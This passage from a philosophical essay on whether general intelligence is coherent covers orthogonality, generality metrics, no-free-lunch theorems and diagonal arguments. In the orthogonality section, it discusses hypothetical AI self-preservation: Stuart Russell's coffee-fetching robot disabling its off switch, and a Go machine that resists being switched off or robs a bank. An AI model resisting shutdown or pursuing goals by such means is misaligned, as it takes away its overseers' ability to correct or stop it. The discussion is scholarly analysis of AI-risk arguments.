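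Bruiger draws a comparison with slavery. Owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to work without constant direction but had no will of their own, yet even a devoted slave's goal was to live. He expects any artificial agent to have the same goal. The comparison is a weak argument that such agents are unavoidable, because slaves were living people who had needs before anyone gave them an order. The question is whether a capable machine must have comparable needs.

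Bruiger's own recommendation also counts against there being a contradiction. He wants people to build tools instead of agents, and discusses the engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal for "comprehensive AI services". Drexler imagines a pool of programs that could provide, on demand, a system for any of "a fully general range of tasks", with no general agent behind them. Bruiger remarks that Drexler argues for this only indirectly, but agrees that superintelligent tools could exist without being agents. If Drexler is right, the pool could take on a very wide range of goals without having any of its own.

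The rest of the contradiction depends on what "autonomy" means. A driverless taxi is autonomous in that it chooses its own speed and lane, but the passenger chooses the destination. A machine that also had to choose its own goals could not be a pure servant. Universal competence requires only the taxi's kind of autonomy, across a far wider range of tasks.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds nearly the opposite view. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, an agent could in theory be very intelligent, very stupid or anything in between and still have almost any *final goal*, meaning one that it pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

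Yudkowsky supports the idea in *Orthogonality Thesis* by imagining an alien who pays people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. Bruiger could answer that they want the money for ordinary human reasons. The example supports the possibility of discretionary goals, because it shows that someone can reason well about paperclips without valuing them for their own sake, but it does not show that a mind could have paperclips as its final goal.

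The weak form in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* holds that because making paperclips is a tractable goal, some possible agent would pursue it, even if evolution never produces one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes another weak version, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, though perhaps not in all. A creature that cared only about paperclips would soon have starved on the African savannah, but a machine with the same goal could run for years in a laboratory where people supplied its electricity.

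Even Bostrom allows exceptions. *The Semi-Orthogonality Thesis* (2015) quotes his remark that a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid "might not remain intelligent for long".

Bruiger rejects the thesis altogether. He says that a true agent's only final goal is to exist, so the thesis is false of such agents, and that a tool's goals are really its programmer's. Heylighen rejects it for language models because they learn facts and values together. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce a condemnation, since that is what people usually write. But Heylighen also says that developers have to train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or blackmail notes, which suggests that a model's knowledge can serve bad ends too.

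Heylighen also objects more broadly that any intelligence with its knowledge separated from its values would be helpless against the frame problem, because it could not tell which facts deserved attention. The paperclip machine would need some way to pick out the relevant facts, but it could learn which facts bear on making paperclips, much as a chess player learns which features of a position bear on winning. Picking out relevant facts requires knowledge suited to the goal, but it doesn't limit what the goal can be.

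Bruiger also doubts that a machine would protect itself for the sake of an assigned goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee will have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. Bruiger answers that a machine with no stake in existing won't do this unless someone tells it to let nothing get in its way. But a chess program that doesn't care about queens still guards its queen without a specific instruction to do so, because its search shows that losing the queen usually makes winning less likely. A program that planned in the wider world could treat its off switch the same way. Behaviour that preserves a system can therefore come from a goal that has nothing to do with survival.

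### Two senses of intelligence in the argument about AI risk

The orthogonality thesis is also part of a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives their version of it:

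- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon say that the first premise is about *general intelligence*, a set of abilities that equals or exceeds human ability in every relevant respect. The second is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the second. A machine that surpassed people in every respect would also surpass them at ethical reasoning, so it could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

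Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. Believers in the risk argument expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing everyone is bad. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the first kind of thought but not the second. Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* takes an approach closer to Bruiger's. It treats the problem of giving machines human values as one of what a system finds relevant.

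Olle Häggström, a mathematician, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go machine could consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", but the answer is no if utility means games won and the killings would not affect the number of wins. He says greater intelligence makes false conclusions less likely, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

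The same reasoning applies when a machine reflects on its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Until its goal changes, it will compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to, so switching will usually look like a mistake. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine switches, and promises a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine would then give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

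Häggström's reply removes the supposed change of meaning, because a machine good enough at achieving its goals in the real world could be dangerous even if it never questioned them. He leaves open the possibility that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's goals and that a superintelligent machine might discover them. But it would also have to act on them, which many people who reason well about ethics fail to do.

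## Generality as a matter of degree

Someone can accept that no system will ever achieve every goal, and that human abilities are lopsided, and still think that general intelligence is real. On this view, generality comes in degrees. Humans have a lot of it, but a system could have more, and a system with less than humans could still have some.

### More general than a chimpanzee

The usual evidence is a comparison with our closest relatives. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people learn a far greater variety of skills. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Evolution can't have prepared people specifically for skyscrapers or the theory of relativity, since no ancestor dealt with either. So human brains presumably have features, missing or weaker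 in chimpanzees, that help with many kinds of learning.

One hypothesis for this difference in breadth is that tasks which look unrelated share much of the same mental work. Steering a ship, forging a blade and fighting with a spear all require people to control their movements and correct errors as they happen, though an ancient Greek would have thought of them as separate trades. A brain that got better at controlling movement and correcting errors would get better at all three.

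Nobody knows how far this overlap extends. Driving a blue car and driving a red car obviously take the same skill. But AlphaGo could play Go at a superhuman level and do little else, although some people had expected that superhuman Go would require general intelligence.

The g factor concerns differences among people, so it is much weaker evidence for this kind of generality, just as ranking pigeons by speed would reveal little about how birds can fly at all.

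A system can also be general without having human-level ability. People have inherited special abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting each other, in addition to whatever makes them general. A machine without these abilities might be less capable than a person overall but still learn a much wider variety of skills than a chimpanzee can.

An agent can also be general without succeeding at every goal. Suppose someone picks a long random string and publishes its *hash*, a value that is easy to compute from the string but practically impossible to reverse. A tiny program with the string stored inside can output it. If the hash is secure, no other agent in the physical universe could work out the string, however intelligent it was. This rules out universal competence, but people can still be more general than chimpanzees.

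In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare two game-playing programs. Deep Blue could play chess but not the simpler game of draughts. A variant of the method behind AlphaGo also broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games. It couldn't drive to the shop for milk, but it was more general than Deep Blue.

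Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice and Beth have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual trips, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps even design the streets of another town. They admit they can't define this idea formally, because they have no way of quantifying challenges and environments.

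### Learning within a chosen scope

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, in an attempt to measure learning formally. He first distinguishes degrees of generality by how unfamiliar a situation a system can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game has no new situations to handle. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs can handle new photographs of cats and dogs. A robot that could enter any kitchen and make coffee would handle unexpected situations across a whole area of activity. People go further and take on kinds of tasks that none of their ancestors faced.

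Chollet compares human generality to physical fitness. If researchers gave people a varied set of athletic tests, the results would probably all correlate, and a general factor of fitness would emerge. People can also do many things their bodies did not evolve for, such as climbing Everest or swimming the Channel. Yet even the fittest person would die on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks the human mind can likewise do far more than evolution prepared it for, but only a small part of what is conceivable.

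His formula is an average over all the tasks in a chosen scope. Leaving out some detail about different courses of training, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Value* is how much the person measuring cares about the task, and *skill* is the level the system reaches. *Priors* are the relevant information the system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet expresses priors and experience as fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task.

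*Generalisation difficulty* is how far a good solution differs from the simplest one that works in training. Suppose a learner sees two points on a number line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed.

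Two systems with priors of 0.1 might reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, one after 0.2 units of experience and the other after 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first system and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

This comparison works only because both systems can learn the task. Chollet says a fair comparison requires a shared scope, a fixed level of skill and similar priors. The formula therefore compares how efficiently two systems learn the same things, not which one has the wider range. The scope could have nothing to do with people, since Chollet regards the value of any scope as subjective, but he recommends human tasks because he thinks they are the only scope researchers can currently assess meaningfully.

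### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (*On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Such a system has finite memory and speed, must work in real time, and must be open to tasks of any content. A junior doctor on a night shift is in this position. Patients arrive at any time, some have problems the doctor has never seen, and there is no time to consider every possible diagnosis.

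Wang considers intelligence a matter of degree, but he contrasts it with fixed ability, such as instinct in animals and ordinary computation in machines. By his definition, a pocket calculator has no intelligence, however accurate it is. Fixed abilities are often simpler and more efficient when conditions stay the same, and nothing works well in complete chaos. Intelligence is most useful between these extremes, where conditions change slowly enough for past experience to remain a guide.

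This differs from Legg and Hutter's approach, which gives no credit for using fewer resources. Wang objects that people don't usually call it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. He also doubts that the scale must continue far beyond humans. If intelligence is a set of principles for coping with scarcity, a machine that follows them might solve more problems than people can, but it wouldn't have a higher kind of intelligence that people could never comprehend.

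Wang defines adaptation as the attempt to use experience, whether or not it succeeds. By this definition, a farmer who plans around thirty years of rainfall records has acted intelligently even if the next year is unlike any of them. But someone could also constantly revise their methods and never get better at anything. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, proposes giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would better match how people describe animals and human experts.

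A system can also adapt within a very small area, as a spam filter does. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) therefore separates intelligence from general intelligence. Intelligence requires only adaptation with limited resources, so a program that learns to sort photographs has it, at least while it is still learning. General intelligence requires adaptation to an open environment, where nobody has fixed the problems in advance and the future may differ fundamentally from the past. A small memory can be enough for a small job, but Xu expects limited resources to be insufficient in an open environment, which brings his definition of general intelligence very close to Wang's definition of intelligence.

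*What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) also starts from adaptation, counting how quickly a system adapts and how much energy it uses. Bennett criticises Chollet as well as Legg and Hutter for treating intelligence as a property of software alone. The same program may succeed in one robot and fail in another, so he wants to assess the software, hardware and surroundings together.

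Bennett considers system A more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and others too. This rule does not involve humans, but he defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

### Two students with the same mark

An agent may score high on a set of tests by being good at a few kinds of problem or fairly good at all of them. One metric distinguishes these cases using a plot of the agent's success rate against problem difficulty. *Capability* is the area under this curve. *Generality* depends on how sharply success falls as difficulty rises, and is highest when the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it.

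Suppose Ana and Ben take a mathematics test with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10. At every level, half of the problems are geometry and half are algebra. Ana solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Ben solves all of the geometry problems and none of the algebra problems. Both get half of the answers right and have a capability of 5.

The metric tells them apart by the average difficulty of the problems they solve, written H. If Ψ is capability, then:

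spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

generality = 1 / spread

Ana's successes have an average difficulty of 2.5, half her capability, so her spread is 0 and her generality is infinite. Ben's successes have an average difficulty of 5, which gives him a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. A normalised version of the score runs from 1 to −1. The table adds Cleo, who solves only the harder half of the test.

| Student | Solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
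|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | All geometry, no algebra | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cleo | Only problems above difficulty 5 | 5 | about 7.1 | −1 |

An agent can therefore be very general but not very capable, like an assistant that can do any simple errand but nothing hard. The metric also applies to a single individual, while the g factor describes a group. Adding a hundred copies of Ben to the class would change the correlations between test scores but not Ana's generality, as long as the difficulty of a problem didn't depend on how many students solved it.

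That condition matters because the result depends on how one measures difficulty. Ben's score makes sense only if a geometry problem at level 7 is as hard as an algebra problem at level 7. Researchers can base difficulty on features of the problem, such as how many things a person has to remember, or on how many test-takers fail it. The score also covers only the problems in the test, so a chess program could earn a perfect generality score on a set of chess puzzles.

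### Mazes, letters and smells

The researchers who devised the metric applied it to people, animals and machines. They gave 23 mazes of varying difficulty to 496 people, whose normalised generality averaged 0.31. About 13 percent scored below zero, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the people who solved the most mazes weren't noticeably more specialised or general than the rest.

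In another test, 48 people and 12 simple programs had to complete series of letters. The people averaged 0.45. Two of the programs, which looked for regular steps through the alphabet, scored well for capability but were less general than most of the people. They could complete some difficult series with such steps but missed easy ones that followed a different pattern.

Humans also had the highest generality when researchers compared how well people, macaques and six neural networks recognised distorted pictures of objects. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92, but the researchers warned that the test itself might have caused this, because it covered only a small range of difficulty. On a different test, based on reinforcement learning, the machines were more general than the people.

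Ten rats had to tell new smells from ones they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. Most scored low on generality, because their success hardly depended on how many smells they had to remember. But the number of smells is probably a poor measure of how hard the task is for a rat, so the low scores don't mean that the rats were specialists.

The researchers also scored 419 programs that sorted irises into three species. They measured difficulty in two ways: by how many similar flowers belonged to another species, and by how many yes-or-no questions it took to classify a flower. A different program ranked as the most general under each measure, even though the flowers and the programs' answers were the same.

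From all the tests, the researchers concluded that humans tend to be more general than other animals and machines. All the machines were from 2021 or earlier, so this finding is weak evidence about current AI systems. Still, the results show that researchers can measure degrees of generality within a test once they have chosen the problems and a scale of difficulty.

### Many dimensions and no single score

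In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel agree that generality comes in degrees, but deny that anyone can put all intelligent systems on one scale without making arbitrary choices. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by the variety of goals and environments a system can handle. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, they call general intelligence a "massively multidimensional matter of degree".

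They imagine someone dividing all mental work into types of task, weighting each type and combining the results into one number. Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while Model Y, which uses different types and weights but is about as plausible, might give a very different result. For example, the score would depend on how much sorting out a cluttered visual scene counts compared with solving word puzzles, and how much existing knowledge counts compared with the ability to reason about something new.

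A single scale would be less arbitrary if all these abilities rose and fell together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this isn't true across species, and expect it to be even less true of AI. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They therefore reject the common picture of AI advancing from narrow to human-level to superhuman, which the philosopher Susan Schneider had also criticised.

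Their view limits how much one can infer from a mistake. Researchers can make an image-recognition program give a photograph a completely wrong label by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. They apply the same caution to successes, so a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has broad abilities.

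Separate scores for capability and generality would probably not satisfy them either, because someone still has to choose the problems and decide which are equally difficult. But they also say chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". If there is no correct scale, they need another way to justify this comparison.

### When "more general than" makes sense

Some comparisons don't need a scale. If one system is at least as good as another at every task, and better at one or more, it *dominates* the other. Here are imaginary scores out of 100 for three systems:

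| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Chess | 60 | 60 | 95 |
| Cooking | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| First aid | 40 | 10 | 50 |

A dominates B, so B's average is never higher than A's, however the four tasks are weighted. B also never has the wider range, whatever the pass mark. With a pass mark of 60, A can do three tasks and B can do two. With a pass mark of 50, each can do three. It is therefore safe to call A more general. Bennett's rule is the same idea with a fixed pass mark.

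Neither A nor C dominates the other, so the scores alone don't show which system is more general. With equal weights, A averages 62.5 and C averages 48.75. If chess counts for 70 percent and each of the other tasks for 10 percent, C leads by 76.5 to 61. Changing the pass mark can also reverse the order. At a pass mark of 60, A can do three tasks and C only one, but at 90, C can do one and A none.

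Dominance works best for comparing a system with an earlier version of itself. Someone who learns Portuguese without getting worse at anything else has become more general. The same is true of a new version of a program that gains skills and loses none.

Dominance is rare between very different systems, because a single exception rules it out. People don't dominate chimpanzees, which climb better, or pocket calculators, which are better at arithmetic, or even the tiny program that stores one secret string. Tools can remove some of these exceptions. A person who has a calculator and knows how to use it can do every sum the calculator can, and much else. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people in vehicles have flown faster than a falcon and dived deeper than a whale.

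If humans can't use tools, the claim that they are more general than a chess machine needs a weaker test, which is whether it holds under every reasonable way of weighting the tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and one of them is to beat the world chess champion. An ordinary person passes the other 99, and Deep Blue passes only the chess task. Deep Blue is more general only if chess has more than half of the total weight. People may disagree about which tasks and weights are fair, but anyone who gives chess less than half can call the person more general without working out the exact weights.

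## Whether any system could be competent at every goal

One system can be more general than another even if no system could be competent at every goal. Several mathematical results bear on whether such universal competence is possible. They prove different things, though people often cite them as if they all proved the same thing.

An ideal can be well defined even if it is impossible to reach, like a frictionless engine. In mathematics, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only a ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts, yet it is clear what such a method would have to do.

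An ideal is incoherent if we cannot consistently say whether anything has reached it. Suppose a contest has one entrant, and the prize goes to whoever does not win it. Under that rule, she should lose if she wins and win if she loses. More talent wouldn't help, and no entrant could come closer than another. An impossible ideal can still be used to rank real systems, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, but an incoherent one cannot.

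### Eight functions and no free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem is easiest to see in a very small learning problem. Each of three inputs, A, B and C, has the label 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C.

The table compares two learners. If A and B have the same label, the "sameness" learner predicts that label for C, and the "difference" learner predicts the other one. If A and B have different labels, both learners predict 0.

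| A, B | C | Sameness learner | Difference learner | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
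| 1, 1 | 1 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With equal weights, both learners are right half the time, and so is every other learner. Whatever labels A and B have, exactly two functions fit them, and those two give C different labels. Each of the 16 possible learners is therefore right about four functions and wrong about four.

David Wolpert proved a general version of this for learning in 1996. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, in which an algorithm checks one point after another to find, say, the highest. They showed that any two search algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible function on a finite set of points, if only checks of new points are counted. Averaged over all possible landscapes, someone looking for the highest point would do no better by walking uphill than by walking downhill or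 choosing each step at random.

Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case for specialisation on this theorem. But the theorem doesn't support specialisation, because specialists do no better than other systems on the uniform average. They also argue that a system which spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that every task must be learned separately, but a child who learns long multiplication once can apply it to any pair of numbers.

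### Whether the world is a uniform sample

One reply is that the problems people meet are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. In the last column of the table, the two constant functions have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. With these weights, the sameness learner scores 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the difference learner scores 1/3.

Equal weights are a very strong assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that using them amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. However many labels a learner has seen, the next one is still as likely to be 0 as 1, so all learners tie.

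The tie is also easy to break. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, search algorithms tie over a set of equally likely functions only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the labels among the inputs always produces a function in the set. The three functions with a single 1 form such a set, and any order of checking finds the 1 after two looks on average. If the function with its 1 at A is removed, checking C and then B takes 1.5 looks on average, while checking A, B and C in that order takes 2.5. Only 15 of the 255 possible sets of these eight functions are closed under permutation. With ten inputs, only 2,047 of roughly 10^308 sets are.

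*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes how real problems differ from a uniform sample. Almost all random data is incompressible. At most one in 512 random bit strings has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real data sets can usually be compressed a great deal because they contain patterns.

They also found that learning programs are biased toward simple patterns even in areas nobody designed them for. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the images to a small network built for image recognition. The network classified them well, although they contained no shapes. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained language models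 were more likely to produce simple repeating sequences than complicated ones.

Wolpert and Macready had anticipated part of this reply. They agreed that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but pointed out that this alone doesn't favour any particular algorithm. In the example of the eight functions, suppose the extra weight goes to 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 instead of the constant functions. The weights are just as unequal as before, but now the difference learner scores 2/3 and the sameness learner 1/3. To justify a choice of learner, one has to know what structure the problems have, not just that they have some.

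Goldblum and colleagues do specify a structure, namely simplicity. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) objects that replies of this kind just assume that simple problems are more likely. One such reply is *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), which contrasts uniform weights with weights that favour simplicity. Wolpert imagines two universes that have produced the same data so far but will differ from now on. By definition, their inhabitants cannot tell from any evidence gathered to date which one they live in.

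Scientists often choose between methods by *cross-validation*, which means testing each method on data held back from its training and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert says that without some assumption about the world, there is no reason to favour this over keeping the method that does worst, though he finds it hard to imagine anyone preferring to do that.

This is the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, and it applies to bridges and medicines as much as to intelligence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that Wolpert must justify his position too, because he never shows why all problems should count equally. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that taking the uniform average seriously would make general learning futile, "which contradicts our experience".

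Goldblum and colleagues therefore have a good answer to anyone who cites the theorem as proof that every kind of problem needs its own specialised learner. Their answer does not show that one learner could be competent at everything, because part of the theorem holds whatever the weights are. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, for any learner that relies on data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. For example, the sameness learner gets the function 0, 0, 1 wrong, while the difference learner gets it right. A learner could be right about all eight functions only if it guessed both 0 and 1 after seeing two zeros.

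Competence at every goal is impossible here, but the idea is coherent. A score of eight out of eight has a clear meaning, even though one can prove that no learner gets more than four.

### An environment built to defeat one agent

The *diagonal argument* is a way to find a task that a particular program will fail. It is named after a proof in which the mathematician Georg Cantor changed the digits along the diagonal of a table.

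Consider a program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. It guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. Someone can defeat it by working out each guess in advance and writing down the opposite digit. The program first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. The program then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. Now there is a tie, so it guesses 0, and the next digit is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the program is wrong every time, even though a child would soon spot the pattern.

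A better program could learn to recognise alternating digits, but the same method would produce a different sequence that it would predict wrongly. This works for every predictor that a computer can run, because a computer can also run the predictor and reverse each prediction.

The same argument applies to agents. Suppose an environment has two buttons and contains a copy of the agent's program. In each cycle, it runs the copy to determine which button the agent will press, then rewards only the other one, so a deterministic agent never earns a reward. Choosing at random does not solve the problem, as Legg (2006) explains for predictors in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. The environment can estimate which button the agent is less likely to press and reward only that one, so the agent does no better than chance.

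Other agents can succeed at this task. If the first agent is deterministic, the winning button in each cycle is computable, so a second program could list the winning buttons. The argument therefore rules out only a single program that succeeds at every task of this kind.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write formal rules for learning from experience. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, reduces it to two conditions:

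- The method eventually predicts every computable pattern correctly.
- The method is itself computable.

No method can meet both. A mixture of all computable predictors, which updates its weights as AIXI does, can meet only the first. Measured in bits, a predictor's loss is one when it gives a probability of 1/2 to what actually happens, and two when it gives a probability of 1/4. If a predictor starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss will never exceed that predictor's by more than ten bits, on any sequence of any length. But no computer can run the mixture or AIXI.

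The mixture exists as a mathematical object, so the ideal of learning every computable pattern is coherent. But no computer could achieve it, and neither could a brain if a computer could in principle simulate one.

Even unlimited computing power would not make an agent competent at every goal, because an agent may have only one chance, whereas a predictor can recover from early mistakes. Suppose an agent must choose once between two identical doors, with no clue as to which is better. In one environment, the left door leads to a lifetime of reward and the right door to nothing. In another, the doors are reversed. Some agent succeeds in each environment, but none succeeds in both, since it would have to go through both doors.

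### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

No computable predictor can learn every sequence. In a paper he wrote alone before he and Hutter published *Universal Intelligence*, Legg proved that no short program can learn even every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

His proof builds on the diagonal argument. The sequence that a predictor always gets wrong is hardly more complex than the predictor, because running the predictor and reversing each guess produces that sequence. Suppose a predictor is 500 bits long and the instructions for reversing its guesses take another 50. The predictor is then always wrong about a sequence with a complexity of at most 550 bits. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, a predictor must therefore have a complexity of roughly *n* bits or more.

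A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will eventually make only correct predictions on any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning. But no simple predictor can learn all sequences of even moderate complexity.

Legg also showed how to build a predictor that is nearly as simple as this limit allows. It runs every program of up to *n* bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the digits so far. Some of these programs will stall, so the predictor needs a count of those that will produce digits forever. No general method can calculate this count for every *n*, so someone would have to supply it. The count accounts for most of the predictor's complexity.

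Legg proved that, for any consistent system of axioms rich enough to express the question, there is a level of complexity above which no one can prove that a particular program learns to predict all sequences of that complexity. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and output the predictor it described. That is impossible, because the short program would then be a short description of the predictor, and a predictor that powerful has no short description. Legg estimated that the limit would be around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. He concluded that beyond some point people would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

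He extended these results to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring reward.

However, the sequences that require a complex predictor are unlikely to come up in practice. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program can produce the *n*th digit in fewer than 2^*n* steps. That limit allows about 10^30 steps for the hundredth digit. So Legg's theorem is poor evidence that a system for real-world problems has to be complicated.

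But that short predictor would need an impractically long time to run. When time is limited, the diagonal argument applies again. A sequence that takes only slightly more than a second per digit to produce can defeat a predictor that takes one second per guess. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 that defeated the first program was very easy to compute.

### Goals that no program can achieve

In the diagonal argument, each program fails at a task that another could do. Other goals are beyond every program, such as determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It would eventually stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false.

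Suppose a program called Judge could always determine correctly whether a given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a second program that runs Judge on its own code, then runs forever if Judge outputs "it stops" and stops if Judge outputs "it runs forever". Judge would be wrong about the second program either way, so Judge cannot exist.

The answer to any single question of this kind is either "it stops" or "it runs forever", so a program that always prints the first answer or one that always prints the second will get it right. No single program can answer every such question correctly, and mathematicians call a problem with this property *undecidable*.

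The goal is still coherent, since every program either stops or doesn't. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, argue that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can answer such questions about machines of its own type. An imaginary machine more powerful than any computer could answer them for ordinary programs without contradiction, but not for machines like itself.

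Legg and Hutter's measure excludes this goal because it covers only computable environments. An environment that immediately rewarded every correct answer would have to compute which answers are correct, so it would not be computable. But a person can easily choose this goal, and universal competence includes any goal a person chooses.

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a universal problem solver cannot exist if the range of problems is unrestricted, because some problems are undecidable. If someone restricts the range until success is possible, Majumdar argues, the restriction alone explains the success. The paper concludes that the idea of a universal problem solver is "either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty".

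The first half of the dilemma is right. A natural restriction to tasks that at least one program can do doesn't avoid the problem, because the diagonal argument uses only such tasks. The second half goes too far, because a claim of competence over a stated range has content as long as the range is wide and someone could fail. For example, a licence to drive any car doesn't cover lorries or aeroplanes, but an employer still learns something useful about the driver from it.

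### "Fail at this task"

Goals that refer to the agent itself are more likely to be incoherent. Losing at chess on purpose is a coherent goal, because the rules of chess determine who has lost, whatever the players wanted. "Fail at this task" has no separate rule of that kind. An agent that fails has done what the task required, so it has succeeded, which means it hasn't failed. The goal contradicts itself, as in the contest with the impossible prize.

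An environment that expressed the goal "Fail at this task" would have to give a reward if and only if it gave no reward. No such environment can exist, so the paradox never arises in Legg and Hutter's formula. "Succeed at this task" has the opposite problem. Whatever the agent does, the result can be called either a success or a failure without contradiction, so the instruction doesn't tell the agent to do anything.

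The goal "press the button that you will not press" is well defined, because anyone can see that whichever button the agent presses is the wrong one. No agent can achieve this goal, however powerful it is, though a bystander can easily press the button that the agent doesn't. Some ordinary goals also exclude certain agents. For example, no machine can cross the English Channel without help from any machine, though a strong swimmer can.

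One agent's success can also rule out another's. Suppose two agents are both supposed to be universally competent, and one wants a certain door to be open at noon while the other wants it shut. At most one of them can succeed. An agent that could achieve any goal in any environment would have to succeed even against a perfect copy of itself, which would also have to succeed.

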